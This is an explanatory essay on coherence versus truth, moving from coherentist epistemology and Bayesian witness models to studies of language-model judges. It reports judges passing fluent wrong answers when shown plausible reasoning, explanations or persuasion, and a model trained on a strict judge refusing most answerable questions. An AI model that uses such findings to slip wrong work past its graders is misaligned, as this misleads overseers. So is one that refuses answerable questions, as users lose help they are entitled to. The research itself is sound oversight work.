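# Coherence and truth in AI self-assessment, and what the gap means for oversight

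## What coherence is, and when it is evidence of truth

Coherence is the degree to which the claims in a set fit together and support one another, whereas a claim is true when it matches the facts. Readers who cannot check the facts often trust the most coherent account. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now in the same position because developers use them to grade answers, sometimes including answers the same model wrote. Philosophers have long debated the link between coherence and truth, and since the mid-1990s they have used probability to answer parts of the question exactly.

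### Two accounts of a bridge

Suppose two people write short histories of a bridge that opened in 1883. Anna believes it opened in 1873 and correctly calculates everything else from that date. She writes that the bridge turned 50 in 1923, was 67 years old when engineers strengthened it in 1940, and reached its centenary in 1973. Ben has the correct opening year. He puts the fiftieth anniversary in 1933 and the bridge's age in 1940 at 57, but he mistakenly puts the centenary in 1993. Anna's account contains four false statements but no contradiction. Readers can find Ben's one false statement by subtraction, because it contradicts the opening year he gives.

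Suppose that Anna and Ben both write well. Their accounts are then equal in fluency, which is how easily a text reads and depends on its grammar, style, layout and transitions between sentences. But only Anna's account has internal consistency, the absence of contradictions among the claims in one text or one set of answers. A contradiction proves that at least one claim is false, though not which one. Anna's account is consistent but wrong throughout, so consistency does not prove that any claim is true.

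A set of claims is coherent when the claims are consistent and also support one another. The philosopher Laurence BonJour illustrated the difference between consistency and coherence with two sets of three claims. One set is that all ravens are black, this bird is a raven, and this bird is black. The other is that this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. Both sets are consistent, but only the claims about ravens support one another. Anna's account is coherent because a reader who accepts any one of her dates has a reason to accept the rest.

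Researchers who grade model output have had to draw the same distinction. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) altered the internal states of three small language models while the models wrote, to test whether their answers stayed coherent. The original instructions told the grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to ignore factual correctness but also to reserve the top mark for answers free of hallucinations (fabricated claims presented as fact). The researchers rewrote these conflicting instructions to separate intelligibility and connected ideas from factual accuracy, and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, regrade 960 stored answers. Of these, 872 received full marks, although some of the questions were about things that do not exist, such as the side effects of an invented drug. If nearly every answer from a small model is coherent, even under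 deliberate interference, a high coherence score does little to help a reader decide which answers to believe.

The generator is the model that produces the answer being checked. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right or which of several answers is better. Ground truth is the correct answer as established by a source other than the model or judge being tested, which for the bridge might be the town's records. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers is right about roughly eighty of them. Oversight is any procedure by which people, or models acting for them, check and correct what an AI system produces. A judge who has both histories of the bridge but no access to the records will find a fault in Ben's and none in Anna's. If oversight relies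 on that judge alone, it will favor Anna's history, even though it is the worse account.

### Coherentism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines coherentism as the view that a belief is justified by cohering with other beliefs. Coherentism is a theory of what gives a person good reason to believe something. Most of its modern defenders accept that facts, rather than coherence, make a claim true or false.

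The view owes much of its appeal to a puzzle about reasons. Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She needs a reason to believe that she has prepared well, then a reason for that reason, and so on without end. If she stops at a belief that needs no support, she has to explain why it needs none. If she returns to a belief she has already used, she has supported nothing. BonJour argued in a 1985 book that justification belongs to the whole system of beliefs, rather than passing along a chain from one belief to the next. The system is justified when it is coherent enough, and a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system.

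An old objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so a system could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. A sharper form of the objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there are others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Anna could have started from 1863 or from 1891, and her sums would have worked out just as well. Every year she might have picked gives a different coherent account. At most one of these accounts is true, and coherence gives no reason to prefer it.

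Most leading coherentists have responded by giving special standing to beliefs that lie close to experience, namely those about what a person seems to see, seems to remember or hears from a witness. These beliefs have some credibility before coherence is considered. Philosophers call this position weak foundationalism. It changes the question from whether coherence can justify beliefs by itself to how much it adds when the beliefs come from sources that already have some credibility.

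### Agreement between witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis described the standard case in 1946, in which several witnesses, none very reliable, independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but Lewis argued that their agreement is strong evidence, because false witnesses could tell any of a great many stories and would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. He compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a huge number of marbles.

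The simplest version has a yes/no question, such as whether the bridge opened before 1880. Write p for the probability of "yes" before anyone reports, and r for the chance that a witness reports correctly, whichever answer is right. If the answer is yes, n independent witnesses will all report yes with probability rⁿ. If the answer is no, they will all report yes with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these into the probability of yes after n unanimous reports:

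p·rⁿ / (p·rⁿ + (1 − p)·(1 − r)ⁿ)

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann derive a more general formula. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, let a witness be better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones, and the formula above is the case in which the witness is equally good at both. With p at 0.5 it has these results:

| Witnesses | 1 report | 3 reports | 10 reports |
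|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Copies of one report that has a 60% chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Independent, right 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent, right 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Right 60% of the time, with a one-in-ten chance that all copy one report | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Each independent "yes" from a witness who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 58, so reports that are weak evidence individually can together make the answer nearly certain. Reports from witnesses who are right half the time leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. When witnesses are wrong more often than right, their agreement is evidence against what they agree on.

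The bottom row matters most in practice. It shows that even a small suspicion of copying makes ten unanimous reports weaker evidence than three. Ten independent witnesses of this quality would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, so when ten reports do agree, copying is the more likely explanation, and their combined value as evidence falls towards that of a single report.

Witnesses can also lose their independence without copying one another. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry with three sources. One reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but they are weak evidence if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, and equally weak if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported the knife and the affair after inferring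 them from it. Anna's history of the bridge has this second fault. Her anniversaries seem to be four pieces of information that confirm one another, but three of them are inferred from the opening year, so a reader has only one independent report.

The formula requires conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one witness's report makes no difference to what another is likely to report. The reports can still look related, because good witnesses agree when they have all seen the same fact, and that agreement is what makes their testimony valuable. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that full independence is not necessary, since a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without removing it.

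When a question has many possible answers, agreement can be good evidence even if each witness is usually wrong. Suppose that ten opening years are equally likely, and that each witness names the right one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong years at random. Two witnesses who agree are right with probability 0.62, and three with probability 0.86. "Better than chance" here means more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The calculation assumes that mistakes are scattered across the wrong years. If most of the mistaken witnesses have read an old guidebook with a misprinted date, they will tend to give the same wrong year, and the calculation no longer applies.

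### Whether coherence can start from nothing

Lewis held that agreement among witnesses can add credibility only if each witness already has at least a little. BonJour thought Lewis's own example proved the opposite. If the witnesses are independent, he argued, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if each report is worthless on its own.

Olsson proved that Lewis was right, at least when independence means conditional independence. A report is useless if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, which happens only if the report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. If two witnesses are independent, the probability of getting both reports is the product of their separate probabilities. Two useless reports together are therefore also just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so they too leave its probability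 unchanged. The same holds for any number of such witnesses.

Michael Huemer published an early version of this refutation in 1997 but later came to think it was mistaken. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he attributed the mistake to the assumption of conditional independence, which he now thinks poorly captures what people mean by independent witnesses. He replaced that assumption and the standard definition of a useless report, and showed that a coherentist can then hold BonJour's view without contradiction. The gain is modest, because he showed only that agreement between such witnesses could raise the probability of a claim, not that it must, and because the standard definitions have long been used in statistics and computer science.

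Lewis was too optimistic in thinking that nobody needed to know how credible the witnesses were, as long as they had some credibility, because enough coherence would make up the difference. Olsson objects that the amount of coherence needed depends on how credible the witnesses are. Ten unanimous reports from witnesses who are right 60% of the time bring the probability to 0.98. If the witnesses are right 51% of the time, ten unanimous reports bring it only to 0.60, and it takes about a hundred to reach 0.98. Someone who knows only that the sources are better than chance therefore can't tell whether ten agreeing reports are strong evidence or almost none.

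### More coherent and less probable

In the witness cases, many sources make the same claim, whereas a text usually makes many claims. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in *What Price Coherence?* (1994) that adding a claim to a set can make the set more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole.

Their example is a detective story, which Merricks (1995) quotes in full in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*. A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses claim to have seen him do it. But another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time, so the detective's beliefs conflict. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes her beliefs fit together, but it also adds a claim that could be false. The probability that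 two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either, and it is lower unless one guarantees the other. The larger set of beliefs is therefore more coherent but less likely to be free of error.

Merricks accepts the arithmetic but denies that it counts against coherentism. He argues that people want true beliefs, which is a different goal from avoiding any false ones, since the surest way to do that is to believe almost nothing. Adding the belief about the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more probable without making any individual original belief less probable, so the coherent set is the better guide to whether Dunnit did it.

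Another reply is that Klein and Warfield left some of the evidence out of their calculation. The detective found evidence of the twin, so the relevant quantity is the probability of the claims given the reports. In a standard example, one source reports that a pet called Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together poorly until a third source reports that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand pets include 8 penguins, 2 other flightless birds, 490 flying birds, 490 flightless animals that are not birds, and 10 bats. Before any reports, the chance that a random pet is a flightless bird is 1%, and the chance that it is a penguin is lower, 0.8%, as Klein and Warfield would expect. Now suppose that the sources are independent and that each report is five times as likely when it is true as when it is false. After the first two reports,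 the probability that both are true is about 5%. After the third, the probability that all three are true is about 17%, so the larger, more coherent set is more probable given three reports than the smaller set was given two.

Coherence counts as evidence in the penguin case because a separate source supports the claim about the penguin. Without such a source, Klein and Warfield's point still holds. A writer who invents a detail to close a gap in a story makes the text more coherent, but also adds a claim that could be false, without adding any evidence. A language model does the same when it supplies a plausible connecting detail.

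### The impossibility results

Suppose two sets of reports come from equally good sources that are independent and better than chance. Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that even in these favourable conditions, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable.

A measure of coherence here means any number calculated from the probabilities of the claims alone, regardless of who reported them. Philosophers have proposed many. One is overlap, the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Another, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. The two measures can disagree. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. One pair of witnesses both accuse Steve, and another pair both accuse "Steve, Martin or David".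 Overlap is 1 for both pairs because each pair agrees completely. Shogenji's measure is 10 for the first pair and about 3.3 for the second, because agreement on something specific is more striking. Philosophers have not settled on one measure, and the theorems do not require choosing one.

Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of three different claims. They hold fixed both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all three claims are true. What varies is how the remaining probability is spread over the ways of being partly wrong. Their formula divides the prior probability that everything is true by a sum in which each way of being partly wrong counts for less the more false claims it involves. The following figures, invented for illustration, produce the reversal on which the proof turns:

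| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three claims are true | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All three are false | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability that all are true after reports from good sources | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same after reports from weak sources | 0.32 | 0.33 |

A good source here is ten times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, and a weak source twice as likely. With good sources, the main remaining risk is that a single claim is false, which is less likely in set A. With weak sources, the chance that two claims are false also matters, and it is much higher in set A. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less probable. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann trace this conflict to three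 assumptions: that all sets of claims can be ranked against one another by coherence, that the sets may be of any size, and that coherence contributes separately to how far one should believe them.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, works with something simpler, two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each is either a truth-teller, who makes the claim exactly when it is true, or a randomiser, who makes it with a probability equal to its prior probability, whatever the facts. Nobody knows which. If h is the prior probability of the claim and s the chance that a witness is a truth-teller, the probability of the claim after both reports is

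(h + s(1 − h))² / (h + s²(1 − h))

When s is 0.2, agreement raises a surprising claim, with h at 0.1, to a probability of 0.58, and a less surprising one, with h at 0.4, to 0.64. When s is 0.8, the order reverses, and the probabilities are 0.995 and 0.988. A surprising claim starts lower, but randomisers seldom agree on it by accident, and s determines which effect is larger. Olsson proved that if a coherence measure ever gives two such cases different scores, some value of s makes the higher-scoring case the less probable one. A measure can avoid this only by giving all such cases the same score, as overlap does, and then it can't help tell them apart.

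Bovens and Hartmann's result assumes that the prior probability of the whole set is fixed, while Olsson's lets it vary, because he thinks it is too closely connected to coherence to be one of the "other things" that should stay equal. Olsson also points out that Bovens and Hartmann claimed slightly too much, since their example doesn't rule out a measure that gives their two problem sets equal scores.

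### What coherentists have answered

Many coherentists attack the condition that other things be equal. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann do not clearly hold the right things fixed, and that their result no longer follows if one holds other plausible things fixed instead. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, likewise set out several ways for a coherentist to resist both theorems. This strategy has a limit, because the more one holds fixed, the easier it is for coherence to track truth, until it does so by definition. Olsson (2025) presses that worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though he assesses the replies as a participant in the debate.

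Bovens and Hartmann try to preserve the link between coherence and truth by no longer ranking every pair of sets. They call one set more coherent than another only if, at every level of reliability, the reports raise its probability by a larger share of what complete agreement would have added. Where the order depends on reliability, they hold that there is no fact about which set is more coherent. On this partial ranking, a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. They add that a story's coherence gives some reason to believe it, but that reason may not be enough.

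Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, most cases of higher coherence are also cases of higher probability. This would make coherence a useful but fallible rule of thumb. Lydia McGrew proposed measuring how well the pieces of evidence work together to support a particular hypothesis, instead of how well the reported claims fit one another. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, in which claims cohere when one explains another, does not use probability, and some of its defenders think the theorems therefore don't apply to it. Olsson doubts this, arguing that the contents of a set of reports don't determine how likely they are to be true, whatever framework one uses to describe them.

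The rule of thumb seems the most defensible of these positions, and it is enough for many everyday purposes. It is less reassuring for someone checking a machine's output, whose sources are often neither independent nor of known and equal quality. The theorems assume both conditions, and even then coherence does not guarantee truth.

### The two conditions

Agreement is therefore good evidence when each source is better than chance and the sources do not share their errors. With language models, both conditions are open to doubt. Ten answers from one model all come from the same source, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time, which researchers call a self-consistent error. Two different models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. The claims within a single answer also come from one model, and they may fit together only because the model is good at continuing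 a text. Developers who train a model on whichever labels it finds most coherent are relying on both conditions.

The answers alone don't show whether either condition holds. An evaluator has to compare a source's reports with ground truth to find out how often it is right. Testing whether two sources share their errors means counting how often they gave the same wrong answer among the cases both got wrong.

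## How language-model judges score fluent wrong answers

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model that a developer has told to grade answers. It reads a prompt containing a question, an answer and some criteria, and writes a verdict. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains an instruction, a response, a reference answer that deserves the top score and a description of the scores. The judge has to write feedback followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. With other prompts, the judge marks an answer right or wrong, or picks the better of two answers.

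When a language-model judge has a reference answer, it only has to check whether the answer it is scoring matches. Developers often want answers scored when they have no reference, and then the judge can rely only on the text and what it learned in training.

Developers use verdicts from language-model judges to compare and train models. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used benchmarks, rely on model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Soumik (2026) notes in *Judging the Judges* that GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. In training, the judge's score serves as a reward, so the model being trained becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well.

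A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), single judges rejected between seven and twelve of twelve right answers about the capitals of former states. A model trained on one judge's verdicts then refused 82% of such questions that it was able to answer correctly. Those judges were too strict, but a judge can also be too lenient and reward wrong answers. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge passes as right, measures this leniency.

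### When the judge can read the reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reading the chain could help a judge by exposing a bad step, or mislead it by making a wrong answer look well supported. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested which happens. The reasoning and answers came from three sizes of the open model Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. The ten judges ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (combining facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

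Each judge received the question and answer, once with the generator's reasoning and once without, but no reference answer. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not, without reasoning first. Another model determined which answers were correct by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers.

On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of its answers right. The same model acting as judge passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Tu and colleagues also report "overconfidence", which their text defines as the share of wrong answers that a judge passes. The figures in their tables are actually shares of all answers, right and wrong together. Dividing them by the share of answers that were wrong, 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and 53.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, gives these false acceptance rates:

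| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning from the small generator misled the small judges but helped two of the three strong ones. One question asked who the girl is in Green Day's song "21 Guns". The right answer was Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B first placed the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then suggested that a fan had taken part in the video, named her as Amanda Kessel, and said she was connected to the band through a friend. The reasoning was consistent after the first mistake, and small judges accepted it.

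In another example, Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States, and it answered 1958. Like Ben's history, its reasoning contained a clue to the error, because it mentioned 1957, the right year, before dismissing it. Tu and colleagues cite this as a case in which strong judges used the reasoning to reject a wrong answer.

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge that read it. The researchers suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Judges favoring their own work can't be the main cause, since GPT-4o was misled almost as badly as DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Reasoning from the middle-sized generators also misled GPT-4o, raising its false acceptance rate from 29% to 37% for Qwen3-14B and from 32% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. How far a judge can be trusted to read reasoning therefore depends on the model that wrote it as well as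 on the judge.

A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it accepts a larger share of wrong answers, if most of the answers it judges are right. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B got 94% of the answers right, so a judge that passes everything would agree with the ground truth 94% of the time. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the reasoning, its agreement rose from 75% to 95%, but its false acceptance rate also rose, from 40% to 87%. On a set of 140 MATH-500 answers, half of them wrong, the same judge's false acceptance rate rose from 53% to 84%, and its agreement fell from 68% to 58%.

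To test what in a chain of reasoning influences a judge, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. The insertions make the chain less coherent by breaking the connections between sentences. The researchers describe this as disrupting fluency, though each added sentence reads well on its own. With the facts at the start, the Qwen3-8B judge's pass rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. With the facts at the end, the rates fell only to 86% and 39%.

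The answers and the original reasoning stayed the same throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of the answers when the facts came at the start, although 45% were right, so its judgment had not improved. Some suspicion is reasonable, because stray facts about the solar system suggest that the generator has malfunctioned. But the size of the drop shows how much a verdict can depend on whether the text is coherent. Making the inserted facts false lowered most pass rates further, though more falsehoods did not reliably lower them more.

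### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or more willing to accept answers of every kind. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by testing 14 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers used the same 180 answers throughout, 96 of them wrong, and varied only the explanation that came with each.

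Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. That fell to 29.7% with a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words and to 28.6% with the reasoning that had produced the answer. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer more than a third of the time. But the plain explanation also reduced the share of right answers the judges rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

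The researchers analysed these rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. It treats a judge as forming an impression of how correct each answer seems and accepting those that pass a threshold. Write C for the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, I for the share of right answers that it rejects, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

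discriminability: d′ = z(C) − z(I)

criterion: c = ½ [z(C) + z(I)]

Discriminability (d′) measures how far apart right and wrong answers seem to the judge. The criterion (c) measures how readily the judge accepts answers, and a lower value means it accepts them more readily. A plain explanation barely changes d′ when calculated from the average rates, from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also found that explanations made judges accept answers more readily, with no clear change in average discriminability.

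The judges' lower bar for accepting answers can mislead a developer, even though their average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Accuracy fell so little because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. But a developer who used the share of accepted answers to estimate how often the generator was right would have got an average estimate of 67% without explanations and 78% with plain ones, when the true figure was 47%.

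An explanation makes the judges less likely to reject a wrong answer only if it supports that particular answer. Generic text about having examined the image carefully made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made all 14 of them stricter, most by a wide margin. Human raters scored these two kinds of text at about 1.9 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.5 for the plausible explanations they rated. The 41 persuasion techniques tested, from compliments to threats, lowered the rejection of wrong answers on average by about as much as a plain explanation did.

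The judges sometimes accepted wrong answers even when they knew the right ones. On 70 easy questions, they were right 93% of the time when they answered for themselves, but they rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers. That fell to 77% when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations.

Applying the same formulas to the Natural Questions results from Tu and colleagues shows both kinds of change. After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed far fewer wrong answers, but it also failed to pass 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its d′ fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.6. Its agreement with the ground truth improved because it had become stricter on a set where most answers were wrong.

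DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning instead removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-4o's ability to tell the generator's right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's d′, a measure of this ability, fell from 2.6 to 0.4, and GPT-4o's fell from 2.5 to 0.7. A developer can compensate for a judge's lower standard by requiring a higher score, but no threshold restores discrimination that a judge has lost.

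### Faults in the reasoning itself

The judges in these experiments graded final answers. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) asked judges to check the steps instead. It started with 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the previous steps. Judges saw the solution up to that point and said whether the step followed.

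GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the faulty steps, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini accepted 8.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 5.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted so few partly because it was stricter in general, also rejecting 29.6% of sound steps, compared with 11.4% for GPT-4.1. By the formula above, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same discriminability, about 2.15, and differ only in how readily they accept a step. o4-mini's discriminability was higher, at about 2.7.

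These false acceptance rates are much lower than most of those for factual answers. One likely reason is that a reader can check a mathematical step against the text before it, but cannot find out who appeared in a music video by rereading the answer. When correctness depends on following from earlier steps, checking whether the steps fit together is a way to check whether they are correct.

The judges did worse on complete solutions. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the solutions that contained one, but identified the step with the error in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the correct solutions, so many of the reports were probably little better than guesses.

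o4-mini had more trouble catching faults in words than faults in symbols. The altered steps it caught contained considerably more mathematical notation than those it missed. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to justify this with a simple affirmation, such as that the step "directly follows". A judge can compare an equation with the line above it, but it has to judge a sentence by its meaning, and it often accepts one that is plausible.

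Judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. At the highest level of deletion, the average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, when shown which steps were missing, gave a reference average of 2.2, though human scores would have been a firmer standard. The researchers think the judges took surface coherence as a sign of completeness, which fits the scores, but they did not test this directly.

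### Formatting and length

Soumik tested whether layout and length alone affect verdicts. He gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. He measured style bias as the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

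| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for a longer answer with added filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Good formatting can make an answer easier to use, so a mild preference for it might be reasonable. Soumik therefore asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. The human rate is a rough estimate because there were only two annotators, but the gap is wide for most of the model judges.

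Length had less consistent effects. When another model had expanded an answer without adding facts, three judges preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the choice was between a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

Neither test pairs a false answer with a true one, so they show that presentation affects verdicts, but not how often it leads a judge to choose a false answer. LLMBar, a benchmark that Soumik also used, comes closer because each of its pairs has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially attractive. The five judges picked the better answer 67% to 84% of the time. When they were told to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 74% to 87%, and the others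 improved by a few points or stayed level. The same instruction reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether models notice incoherence

A judge without access to the facts should at least catch contradictions, as a reader can with Ben's history. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 25 pairs of short stories. In one version of a story, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. The other version is almost the same, but nothing about Mary conflicts with the order. The paper counts a story as incoherent when readers cannot keep one consistent interpretation of it, which is close to internal inconsistency.

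The researchers tested six open models and found that their internal states reflected the conflict. A simple classifier trained on those states separated coherent from incoherent versions with 80% to 96% accuracy at the end of the conflicting sentence, but its accuracy fell to between 60% and 82% by the end of the story. The models also assigned the conflicting sentence a lower probability than the same sentence in the coherent story.

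The models' stated ratings hardly reflected any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 6.47 and 4.61, but for four of the six models the two averages differed by less than one point. Asking for a true-or-false verdict did not help. Two of the models reasoned before answering, and they sometimes treated harmless details as contradictions, such as a man who goes for walks also doing other exercise.

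The models were more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as a diner receiving chopsticks and then a pizza, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's established traits, such as Mary's vegetarianism. Human reading times showed no evidence of this difference. A model can detect the odd meal from general knowledge of restaurants, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. Checking an unfamiliar document for consistency requires using facts found only in the text, which is the models' weaker ability.

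These results probably understate what newer judges can do, since the sample was small and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. The contrast between internal states and ratings also needs careful interpretation, because the classifier used internal states from the exact place where the conflict occurred and may have detected surprise rather than incoherence. Still, the ratings give reason not to assume that a model that calls a text coherent has checked it for contradictions.

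### Stronger judges

Better models make better judges in several respects. Of the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to reject wrong answers when explanations accompanied them. The content of an explanation had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones with explanations than without. But on a separate set of questions about identifying objects in pictures, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

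*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of the answers affected the newer judges much less. When two answers swapped places, the older judges changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, while none of the newer ones changed more than 6. The newer judges also mark down padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded.

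Their reactions to emotional tone and to invented citations have not become weaker. For questions with definite answers, the researchers took pairs of responses in which one was clearer than the other and rewrote one of the two, either padding it or giving it an emotional tone. The share of pairs in which the judge still chose the clearer response fell as follows:

| Judge | Original pairs | After rewriting |
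|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |

The newer judges lost at least as much accuracy as GPT-4o. Both responses in each pair reached the right answer, so these figures, like those on formatting, show how presentation affects judges, not whether they accept false answers. Some of the emotional rewrites may also have made the better response less clear, in which case the judges were partly justified in no longer preferring it.

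Combining several strong judges does not guarantee better grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 high-confidence grading errors by Jev, a cheap model built to return probabilities instead of text. The median verdict of three higher-tier language models matched Jev's wrong grade on 82 of them.

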